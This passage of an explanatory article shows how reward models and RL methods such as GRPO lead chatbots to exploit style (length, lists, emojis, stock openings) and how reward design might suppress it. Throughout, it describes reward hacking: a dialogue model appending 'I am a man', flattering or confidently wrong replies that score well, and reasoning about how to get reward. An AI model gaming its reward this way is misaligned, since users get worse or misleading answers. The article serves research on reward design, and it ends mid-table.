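# How Reinforcement Learning Teaches Chatbots to Exploit Style, and How Reward Design Can Suppress It

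## How a chatbot learns from a reward, and what a stylistic artifact is

In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Chatbot developers use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text, largely to make its replies more helpful and more pleasant to read. Nobody has a formula for a good reply, so developers have to score replies with a proxy for quality. That score can rise while the replies get no better or get worse, and several familiar chatbot habits, such as padding, emojis and opening with "Certainly!", can arise this way.

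### A dialogue model that announced its gender

The problem predates ChatGPT. In *Stylistic Dialogue Generation via Information-Guided Reinforcement Learning Strategy*, Su, Cai and colleagues (2020) tried to build Chinese-language chatbots whose replies would sound recognisably male or female. They first trained a classifier to distinguish male, female and neutral replies, which it did with about 91.7% accuracy. One of the methods they compared, an earlier technique by Tong Niu and Mohit Bansal, used the classifier's score as the reward for a dialogue model. That model raised its score by adding a gendered phrase to the end of a generic reply, such as "I am a man" for the male style or "I like him" for the female one. The male version's reply to a user who gets up at five every day was (in translation) "Just keep sleeping, I am a straight man and I like you."

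Five human annotators then marked each reply from 1 to 5, once for style and once for the quality of its content. In the male setting, the reward-trained model scored 4.58 for style and 2.31 for quality, while a model that had only imitated human replies scored 2.99 and 3.13. The reward did produce the style, but quality was about 0.8 points lower. Su and colleagues say this happened because there are far too many possible replies for training to explore, so it reinforces the few common phrases that already score well. Their own method let the model choose freely only where the human reference reply had a strongly gendered word, and held it to the reference everywhere else. That model scored 4.03 for style and 3.02 for quality.

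In reinforcement learning terms, the dialogue model is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, and the classifier's score is the *reward*. Adding "I am a man" is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the true objective to get worse. The looser definition also covers a chatbot that raises its score by adding emojis while its answers stay equally good.

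The 2020 case is unusually clear because the classifier measured only style. The reward for a modern chatbot is supposed to measure quality, but style affects it in a less obvious way.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

That route starts with a labeller, who reads a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. This gives a *preference pair* of one chosen and one rejected reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the pipeline that follows. Developers collect comparisons because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the chosen reply is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. The pair also doesn't record why the labeller chose that reply. In early work at Anthropic, labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used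 only which reply they preferred. Lambert's chapter on preference data lists several biases that can enter at this stage. Labellers can give too much weight to how a reply begins, or favour replies that are long, heavily formatted or flattering.

The next step turns the pairs into a *reward model*, which can score any reply, including ones that no labeller has seen. Developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number, r. To train it they assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

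P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If both replies have the same score, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen replies relative to those of rejected ones. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability or the loss.

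The same formula determines how much a stylistic preference adds to a reply's score. Suppose labellers compare pairs of equally good replies, one of which ends in an emoji, and pick the emoji version 55 times in 100. The average loss is then lowest when the emoji version scores higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The loss does not distinguish this 0.2 from 0.2 earned by being more accurate. Both are combined into a single score, and the policy is trained only on that score.

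Scores can also come from an *LLM judge*, a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare replies. Lambert puts the cost of each judgement at under a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human one, and notes that LLM judges tend to favour their own writing. A developer can also give the judge a *rubric*, a written list of criteria to check, often a separate list for each prompt. One rubric he reproduces, for a request about a museum exhibit, requires exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period. A reward from any of these sources is *weak* if it tracks quality so loosely that a policy can raise it without answering better.

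### From the score to the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model requires no further training of the chatbot. In *best-of-N* sampling, the chatbot generates N replies and shows the user the one with the highest score. Users will therefore see more of whatever the reward model overvalues.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It repeats four steps:

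1. The policy generates a group of replies to the same prompt. Each is a *rollout*; DeepSeek used 64 per question.
2. The reward model scores every reply.
3. Each reply gets an *advantage*: its own score minus the group's average.
4. An update makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Take a group of four in which two replies end in an emoji, and the reward model adds 0.2 for it.

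| Reply | Worth of the content | Added for the emoji | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | none | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | none | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The average score is 0.9. The two emoji replies have an average advantage of +0.1 and the two plain ones −0.1, even though the content of each pair is worth 0.8 on average. Reply 3 has better content than reply 2, but they get the same score because reply 2's emoji exactly makes up the difference. The two replies with better content, 1 and 3, also have an average advantage of +0.1. This update therefore reinforces emojis as strongly as better content, and emojis are much easier to produce.

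GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply the same advantage, so the emoji at the end of reply 1 gets as much credit as the sentence that answers the question. Only comparison across many groups can separate their effects on the reward, and if the reward model really does add 0.2 for emojis, more comparison will confirm that emojis raise the reward.

The original formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, this turns +0.2 and −0.2 into about +1.4 and −1.4 without changing their order. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues for dropping this division because it gives some questions more weight than others for no good reason. The paper also finds a length bias in GRPO itself. The formula averages over the tokens of a reply, so a bad long reply gets a smaller penalty per token than an equally bad short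 one. Replies can therefore grow longer in training even when the reward doesn't depend on length, so a rising word count alone doesn't show that the reward model is at fault.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Left alone, this procedure would follow the reward wherever it led. Developers therefore usually subtract a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximises

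average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL term is the average, over replies the policy generates, of the log of each reply's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often writes things the starting model would almost never write. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

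The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, regardless of whether its replies have improved. Suppose the starting model ends one reply in ten with an emoji, and the policy moves to one in two and changes nothing else. The KL term is then about 0.51. At a β of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is 0.02. If an emoji adds 0.2 to a reply's reward, the average reward rises by 0.08. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek rescaled its rewards within each group, but it shows that a stylistic habit can easily add more reward than the penalty takes away. A higher β would hold back real improvements as well as emojis. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026 in training on human preferences, but many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers have switched it off.

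### What counts as a stylistic artifact

A *stylistic artifact* is a surface feature of replies that raises the reward without improving the answer. It must be measurable, either as a yes or no (whether the reply contains "I feel like") or as a number (how many emojis it contains). This follows the definition of an "artifact feature" in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta trains its social chatbots and monitors such features throughout training.

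Length is the most common stylistic artifact. Wang and colleagues trace it to raters who find complex answers hard to assess and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Lists and bold text probably influence raters in a similar way, by making an answer look organized. Emojis can make a reply seem warm.

Stock openings are easy to spot. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), an LLM judge looked for repeated patterns in models' replies after preference training and found that Meta's Llama models used "Certainly" as an opening. The smallest Qwen model, from Alibaba, began nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of those replies were truthful, which suggests that the opening earned a reward regardless of what followed. Models can also have pet words, which are single words they use far more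 often than the subject calls for.

Flattery and unearned confidence are harder to count. A program can search for "you're right that", but it will miss a reply that builds its whole argument around the user's mistaken belief and omits the evidence against it. Wang and colleagues treat this as a deeper form of the same fault. Confidence is unearned when a reply sounds more certain than its evidence justifies, so measuring it requires checking the claims as well as the wording. In practice, measuring either one usually requires a human or machine judge, who may also favor flattering or confident replies.

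Each of these features can be useful. Someone installing a program needs the steps in a numbered list, a frightened patient may be helped more by three paragraphs than by one line, and a confident tone suits a well-established fact. A feature is legitimate if the user would be worse off without it, but it is an artifact if removing it would lower the score without hurting the user.

Real cases are often less clear. Lambert shows how two versions of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, explained reinforcement learning from human feedback. The version without preference training wrote four paragraphs of prose, while the version with it wrote numbered lists with bold labels and separate sections on applications and challenges. Lambert says the two answers gave similar information, but a reader who wants to skim might well prefer the second. He argues more generally that style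 is part of what makes a reply useful. He cites Starling Beta, a chat model of March 2024 whose replies grew longer in training while it climbed ten places on Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the replies of two chatbots. He thinks the added length helped the voters, but the votes don't show whether it did, because he also says that people who judge quickly may find a longer answer more trustworthy.

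The more serious worry is *logically fragile* replies, which read well but contain facts or reasoning that fail when checked. Suppose a user asks whether a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes two hours and 35 minutes will arrive before noon. A chatbot sets out three tidy steps and confidently answers yes, giving the arrival time in bold as 11:15. The train actually arrives at 12:15. Wang and colleagues argue that if the reward depends on whether an explanation looks logical, a confident fabrication will score better than an admission of uncertainty. Counting list items or bold words would not expose the error about the train, because finding it requires adding up the times.

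## Theory: why a small reward for style grows during training

The small emoji bonus of 0.2 in the GRPO example changes the policy little in a single update. How common emojis eventually become depends on the size of the bonus relative to the KL penalty. If training could continue until the policy reached the optimal balance between the two, an exact formula would give the emoji frequency.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

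Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL term. Suppose the policy has reached the best balance for some prompt. Moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another then cannot improve the objective. The move changes the average reward in proportion to the difference between the two replies' rewards. It changes the penalty in proportion to β times the difference between their values of log(new probability / starting probability). These changes must cancel for every pair of replies, so the quantity

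reward − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

is the same for all of them. Rearranging gives

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call this exponential tilting and treat it as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one here.)

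The effect of a difference in reward therefore depends on its size relative to the coefficient β. If one reply scores β more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e, or about 2.7. Each additional β of reward multiplies that ratio by 2.7 again, so even a small bonus can have a large effect if it is several times β.

If a feature appears in 2% of the starting model's replies and earns 0.2 extra reward, with β = 0.05, the bonus is four times β, so the odds of the feature rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The odds go from 0.0204 (2 to 98) to about 1.11, which means the feature now appears in 53% of replies. This assumes that replies with and without the feature start with the same spread of content quality, so the rest of the reward scales the probability of both groups by the same factor.

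| β | Bonus ÷ β | Odds multiplied by | Final share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 55 | 53% |
| 0.025 | 8 | 2,981 | 98% |

At β = 0.05, growth stops at 53% because further growth would add more penalty than reward. Going from 2% to 53% raises the average reward by 0.10 and adds a penalty of 0.07. Going from 2% to 100% would add 0.196 to both. The final share also depends heavily on the starting share. With the same bonus and the same β, a feature that starts in 0.1% of replies ends up in only 5%.

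### What changes in a real training run

The formula describes where unlimited training would end. A real run may stop long before that point, and the policy learns only from the replies it generates, so a feature that never appears can't earn a reward. If a feature appears in 2% of replies, about 27% of groups of 64 contain no example of it. With groups of eight, the figure is 85%. GRPO compares replies within a group, so the bonus has no effect on the update when none of them has the feature. A feature that starts in one reply in a thousand is missing from 94% of groups of 64, and it can disappear by chance if its few early appearances come with poor content.

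Other departures from the formula speed up growth. GRPO originally divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can make the size of the bonus almost irrelevant. Suppose 64 replies are equally good and one of them contains an emoji. That reply gets an advantage of about 8 whether the emoji adds 0.2 to its score or 0.002, because the emoji accounts for all the variation in the group. If developers switch off the KL penalty, there is also no balance point. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring replies, and only the length of the run and the limits of sampling keep the policy from getting there.

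### Why preference data cannot fully separate quality from style

Collecting more comparisons has limits as a way to teach the reward model to judge quality without giving a bonus for style. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even with infinite data. Researchers call such a reward *partially identifiable*. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes this as the primary obstacle to using learned rewards for purposes beyond imitation and reward design.

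The mathematical result is less severe for chatbots than it sounds. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in score. Someone who knew the probabilities for every possible pair could therefore work out the total score of every sequence, up to a constant, but not how that total divides among the steps of the sequence.

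A total score would still not separate quality from style. With perfect data from the labellers who slightly preferred emojis, developers could measure that preference exactly, but they could not tell whether the emojis made the replies more useful to the labellers or only caught their eye. To find out, developers would need information beyond the labellers' choices, such as a check of the facts or the labellers' reasons.

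Real datasets are also far from complete, which creates a larger problem. Suppose every comparison in a dataset is between a 200-word reply with two correct facts and a 100-word reply with one. A reward of one point per fact predicts that labellers will choose the longer reply 73% of the time, and so does a reward of one point per hundred words. The training loss is therefore identical, and would remain so with more comparisons of this kind. The two rewards differ only when the policy writes a new kind of reply, such as a 300-word reply with a single fact, which gets one point under the fact reward and three under the length reward. Reinforcement learning is very likely to find such replies.

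Developers could add comparisons in which the longer answer is less accurate, but length is often real evidence of quality, and a reward model that cannot check facts will predict labellers' choices better if it uses length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. A reward model may learn to score length, and a policy trained on that score can then add words without adding information. Model capacity also seems to matter, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

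Surface features are also correlated with one another. Long replies have more room for lists, headings and bold text, so a dataset may give a fairly good estimate of the combined value of length and formatting but a poor estimate of the value of each feature. This matters for bias substitution, where removing one artifact pushes the policy towards another.

### True reward against proxy reward

If a reward model is wrong in these ways, harder optimisation should eventually stop helping. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure carefully when that happens. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used these labels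 to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted both of their optimisation methods with simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants that depend on the proxy:

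best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a measures the early gain and b the damage. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero, with all the gain lost, at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with N up to 60,000. They add that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

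Larger proxies did less damage, and more comparisons helped once there were over about 2,000. Making the policy larger did not bring the peak much earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no higher gold scores. The penalty worked like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this could depend heavily on their training settings.

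A simple bonus for style would not produce the falling part of the curve. In the worked example, the feature was independent of content, so the formula raises the share of good content exactly as it would without the bonus, and answers keep improving as emojis spread. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a proxy that equals true quality plus noise, where the two are independent and normally distributed. Some of the optimisation is wasted on the noise, but true quality never falls as the proxy rises. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, for example, the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They report seeing this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Quality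 can also fall if the feature displaces content, for instance when a word limit forces a choice between a stock phrase and a fact.

These curves probably understate the problem for style. The gold model learned from human choices, so if the labellers overvalued length, padding shows up as improvement on the curve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

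Later work has mostly extended this result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Quality can therefore peak and then fall even without an explicit reward model, and length is not the only cause.

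Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. They proved, for a simplified model in which rewards follow a bell curve, that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence. Beyond a divergence of about log M, moving further from the starting model cannot buy more true quality. They then repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M 57.1%. Plain log M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the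 slow growth. They used best-of-N and direct reweighting of sampled replies, and name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

More data of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem, because five hundred times as many comparisons raise √log M by only about 40%. In these experiments, the labels also came from the model that defined true reward. If they came instead from people who favour long answers, more labels would only teach the reward model that preference more precisely.

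### Dividing a trait's growth among its causes

Overoptimisation curves track total reward, so they can't show which feature is growing or why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, addresses that question with *Trait Selection Decomposition* (TSD), a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It focuses mainly on misaligned behaviour, where arguments about what training will favour have so far been mostly qualitative. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

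A much simpler calculation, which is not Apollo's, shows what it means to divide up a trait's growth. Start from the reweighting formula and raise the optimisation pressure, 1/β, slowly from zero. Calculus gives the rate at which the trait's share grows:

rate of growth = share × (1 − share) × reward gap

The reward gap is the average reward of replies with the trait minus the average reward of replies without it. The whole right-hand side is the covariance between the trait and the reward. If the reward is a sum of parts, the gap is the sum of the gaps for each part, so we can see how much each part contributes to the growth.

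Suppose emojis appear in 10% of replies, and replies with emojis score 0.20 higher on average. A breakdown of the reward might look like this:

| Source of the gap | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The emoji itself | +0.10 |
| Extra length, which the reward model overvalues | +0.15 |
| Slightly worse content | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.20 |

Most of the growth in emoji use here comes from its association with length. Removing the 0.10 reward for emojis would halve their initial rate of growth, but they would keep spreading because of the remaining gap of 0.10. A trait can spread even with no reward of its own if it tends to appear in replies that score well for other reasons.

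This calculation covers only pressure from the reward, and it treats each prompt separately. It would miss the length bias in GRPO's formula and habits that carry over from one kind of prompt to another. The breakdown also requires a developer to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward model's score, which is difficult when the features are correlated.

### Predictions that training records can test

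The theory predicts that a rare feature with a steady bonus will appear to change little for a long time and then spread rapidly. The formula for its growth rate includes share × (1 − share), which is about 0.02 when the share is 2% and 0.25 when it is 50%. Each equal step in optimisation pressure multiplies the feature's odds by the same factor, so going from 0.1% of replies to 1% takes about as much optimisation as going from 1% to 9%. Developers who count the feature at every saved version of the model can look for this pattern on a logarithmic scale well before users would notice the feature.

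A bonus for emojis in casual chat can also change answers about tax, because the same network writes both. The reweighting formula does not capture this effect because it treats each prompt separately. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to explore a related case, in which initially rare reasoning about how to get reward comes to dominate. It finds that more varied training makes this more likely. A comment on the post adds that this requires updates to transfer between environments.

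Style fits that description well, since an emoji can go into almost any reply while a fact about tax law helps with few. As a rough illustration, suppose that training on each of 100 prompts raises the odds of a feature by 5%, and that every increase carries over in full to other prompts. The odds then rise about 130 times, enough to take the feature from 2% of replies to 73%. Researchers can test for this carryover by counting the feature in replies to prompts where the reward never favored it. The spread of "goblin" in OpenAI's chatbots is one case to examine this way.

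The prediction that reward keeps rising after quality has peaked is the hardest to check, because the reward curve does not show the decline in quality. Testing it requires a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's errors. A second reward model trained on the same preference pairs would probably overvalue many of the same features, so it is a poor choice. Fact checks or fresh human ratings of saved versions of the chatbot would be better, as long as the raters do not mistake length for thoroughness.

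## Studies of preference data: how style enters the reward

A reward model learns from preference pairs, so if labellers tend to choose a particular style, the model learns to reward it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two replies was a list, labellers had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model with no other information about the replies would fit those pairs best by adding log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, to the score of every list. That is three times the emoji bonus in the earlier example. When only one reply contained jargon, labellers had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18.

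The labels can come from people or from an LLM judge, and the loss is the same for both. Users' thumbs-up clicks can introduce other biases, and the policy can also influence the data if it writes the replies being compared. Some biases are hard to see. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour text to which a base model (one with no chat training) assigns high probability, even when two replies are equally correct. A reward model that estimated these preferences perfectly would still favour conventional wording.

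The 65.5% does not prove that labellers wanted lists. The lists may simply have contained better answers, perhaps because stronger models wrote them.

### Comparing chosen and rejected replies

The basic method is to count how often a feature occurs in chosen and in rejected replies. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for length and six other features, including affirmative openings such as "Sure". The table gives the figures for chosen replies first, then rejected ones.

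| Feature | Arena (human votes) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4's verdicts) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4's scores on four criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 3.2% / 2.6% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| Emojis | 0.73% / 0.62% | 1.99% / 1.40% | 1.08% / 1.00% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 22.5% / 24.0% |
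| Links | 1.20% / 1.08% | 1.58% / 1.32% | 3.17% / 2.32% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 10.9% / 11.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences are mostly stronger versions of people's, and that GPT-4 also favors emojis and links, which people do not. The claim about emojis and links looks shaky, since the human votes favor them too, though less strongly. The columns also cover different prompts and chatbots, so they don't compare how people and GPT-4 judge the same replies. The gaps are smaller in UltraFeedback, perhaps because GPT-4 had to score each reply for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average of those scores decided the label.

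Researchers who count features in preference data find only the ones they thought to count. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for features automatically. On RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, it identified length and formatting without being told to look for them. In one part of the test set, longer replies and more heavily formatted replies tended to be the rejected ones. A reward model could therefore score well there by marking down long, heavily formatted replies without closely evaluating their content.

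To measure reward models' own preferences for format features, Zhang and colleagues took 200 replies with each feature, removed the feature and checked which version the model preferred. A neutral model would pick the original half the time. One reward model, FsfairX, was trained on 700,000 pairs from a mixture of datasets. It preferred the version with bold text 95.5% of the time, with lists 68.5%, with links 64.5% and with an affirmative opening 59.5%. It preferred the version with emojis only 15% of the time and the one with exclamation marks 28.5%. All six preferences matched the direction of the gap in its training data, where emojis and exclamation marks were more common in rejected replies and the other four features were more common in chosen ones.

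Bold text appeared in 2.4% of the chosen replies in that data and 1.7% of the rejected ones, a small difference. The 95.5% win rate for bold text could come from a small bonus in the reward model. The two versions differ only in bolding, so a bonus of 0.01 would win as reliably as a bonus of 1.

A model's preferences also sometimes differ from those in its training data. Zephyr, a chatbot that learned from UltraFeedback, preferred exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they were slightly rarer in the dataset's chosen replies. Its developers used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, so Zhang and colleagues computed Zephyr's reward from how much training had changed each reply's probability. Razin et al. (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit reward models of this kind rely more on superficial cues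 in the wording than models with a separate score output. This may partly explain Zephyr's preference for exclamation marks.

### Recognising the writer instead of judging the reply

If stronger chatbots use more bold text, a reward model can do well by recognising which chatbot wrote a reply. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found evidence of this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair included in 20 runs and left out of the other five. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability the model gave to the labeller's choice in the runs that included the pair, minus the average in the runs that left it out. They then tested which of many features predicted this difference.

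One dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs with replies from 21 chatbots. The identity of the chatbot, which the reward models never received, was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models ranked the 21 chatbots much as people did. When a person had preferred a reply from a generally unpopular chatbot, the reward models predicted that preference fairly well if they had trained on the pair and badly if they had not. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate each chatbot's mannerisms with preference and had memorised the exceptions.

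The reward models also favoured longer and more complex replies on unseen pairs, and had to memorise the cases where a person preferred the shorter one. In some of the most heavily memorised pairs, the chosen reply was a single word. The models also generalised easily to replies that complied with a request, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal.

In the second dataset, Community Alignment, every reply came from the same chatbot, so the chatbot's identity could not matter. The reward models memorised the choices of people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the rest in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The models had apparently picked up an effect of how the researchers collected the data.

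These are associations, as the paper acknowledges. The main reward model had only a billion parameters, although a partial repeat with three billion gave similar results. The researchers also trained for three passes over the data when one gave the best accuracy, which probably increased memorisation. The identity result matters more for a policy than the recruitment result, because a policy can imitate a more popular chatbot's phrasing and layout, and a reward model of this kind might give it a higher score for doing so.

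### Formats that the pairs never compare

A reward model's training loss compares only replies to the same prompt, so adding the same number of points to every reply to a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. That number can differ between prompts. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this freedom creates a preference for particular formats. A reward model reads the prompt and the reply together. If every prompt that asks for a technical article comes with two technical articles, the arbitrary extra points can attach to the format of a technical article, because no pair in the data shows that an article is the wrong answer to a request for an advertisement.

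During reinforcement learning, the policy will sometimes write an article when the user asked for something else. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a catchy advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gave −3.01 to a technical article about a "Smart Health Plate", −3.15 to an actual advertisement and −8.50 to a poem. GRPO would cancel a constant shared by all replies to a prompt, but it doesn't remove the extra points for looking like an article, because only some replies in the group get them.

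The proposed fix gives the reward model a second output, trained to predict the average score from the prompt alone. It also adds a training term that pulls both replies' scores towards that prediction. The developers then subtract the prediction from the reward. Subtraction cannot reorder replies to the same prompt, so any improvement in the ranking must come from the extra training term. The corrected model did rank the advertisement first, but the wider results were mixed. Used alone, the fix lowered the reward model's score on a set of chat comparisons from 89.7 to 74.0, and the resulting chatbot's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrected for length raised the MT-Bench score to 3.67. The evidence for the bias is mainly average scores on a dataset the researchers built for the purpose, plus a few examples like the advertisement, so it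 is unclear how common the problem is in ordinary preference data.

### Changing one feature and asking people as well

Counting how often jargon appears in chosen and rejected replies cannot separate its effect from that of the replies' length or quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore wrote pairs that differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, structure (mostly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that both would contain the traces that rewriting leaves. The vagueness questions are about research on language processing. In one pair, one answer gives specific technical details and the other touches on many aspects of the subject without going into any of them.

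Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice as the human judgment. They compared it with the choices of four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, and three LLM judges. They report how often a model chose the version with the feature and how often its choice differed from the human majority's.

The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs overall. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, against 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, against 20.9%. If reward models and people had chosen independently at those rates for jargon, they would have disagreed on 49% of the jargon pairs. They actually disagreed on more than 50%, so the reward models' choices on these pairs carried almost no information about people's choices. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people preferred them about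 as often, and the two disagreed on only about one pair in eight. By the definition used here, that is weak evidence that lists are an artifact. Reward models also preferred sycophantic versions no more often than people did, while LLM judges preferred them about 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

The disagreement rates are less reliable than the overall preferences because the human verdicts were noisy. The paper's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people choosing at random would average 0.75. Agreement was 0.72 on length and 0.74 on sycophancy, so the majority verdict on a single pair means little for those features. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 0.86, but the three judges for that feature were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

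The training data only partly explains these preferences. Across the five features, the average correlation with preference on the rewritten pairs was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. In the Skywork sample, replies with lists and jargon tended to be preferred, as we would expect if the bias came from the data. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the sample's labels were related to the feature in about the same way as people's judgments of the rewritten pairs, and in those pairs people usually preferred the shorter reply. A simple imbalance in the labels therefore doesn't seem to explain why these reward models score long answers highly.

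### Correcting the data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with extra training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither reply had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply, and kept the original reply as the chosen one. They trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding some ordinary Arena data for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

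| Feature | Preference for the version with the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
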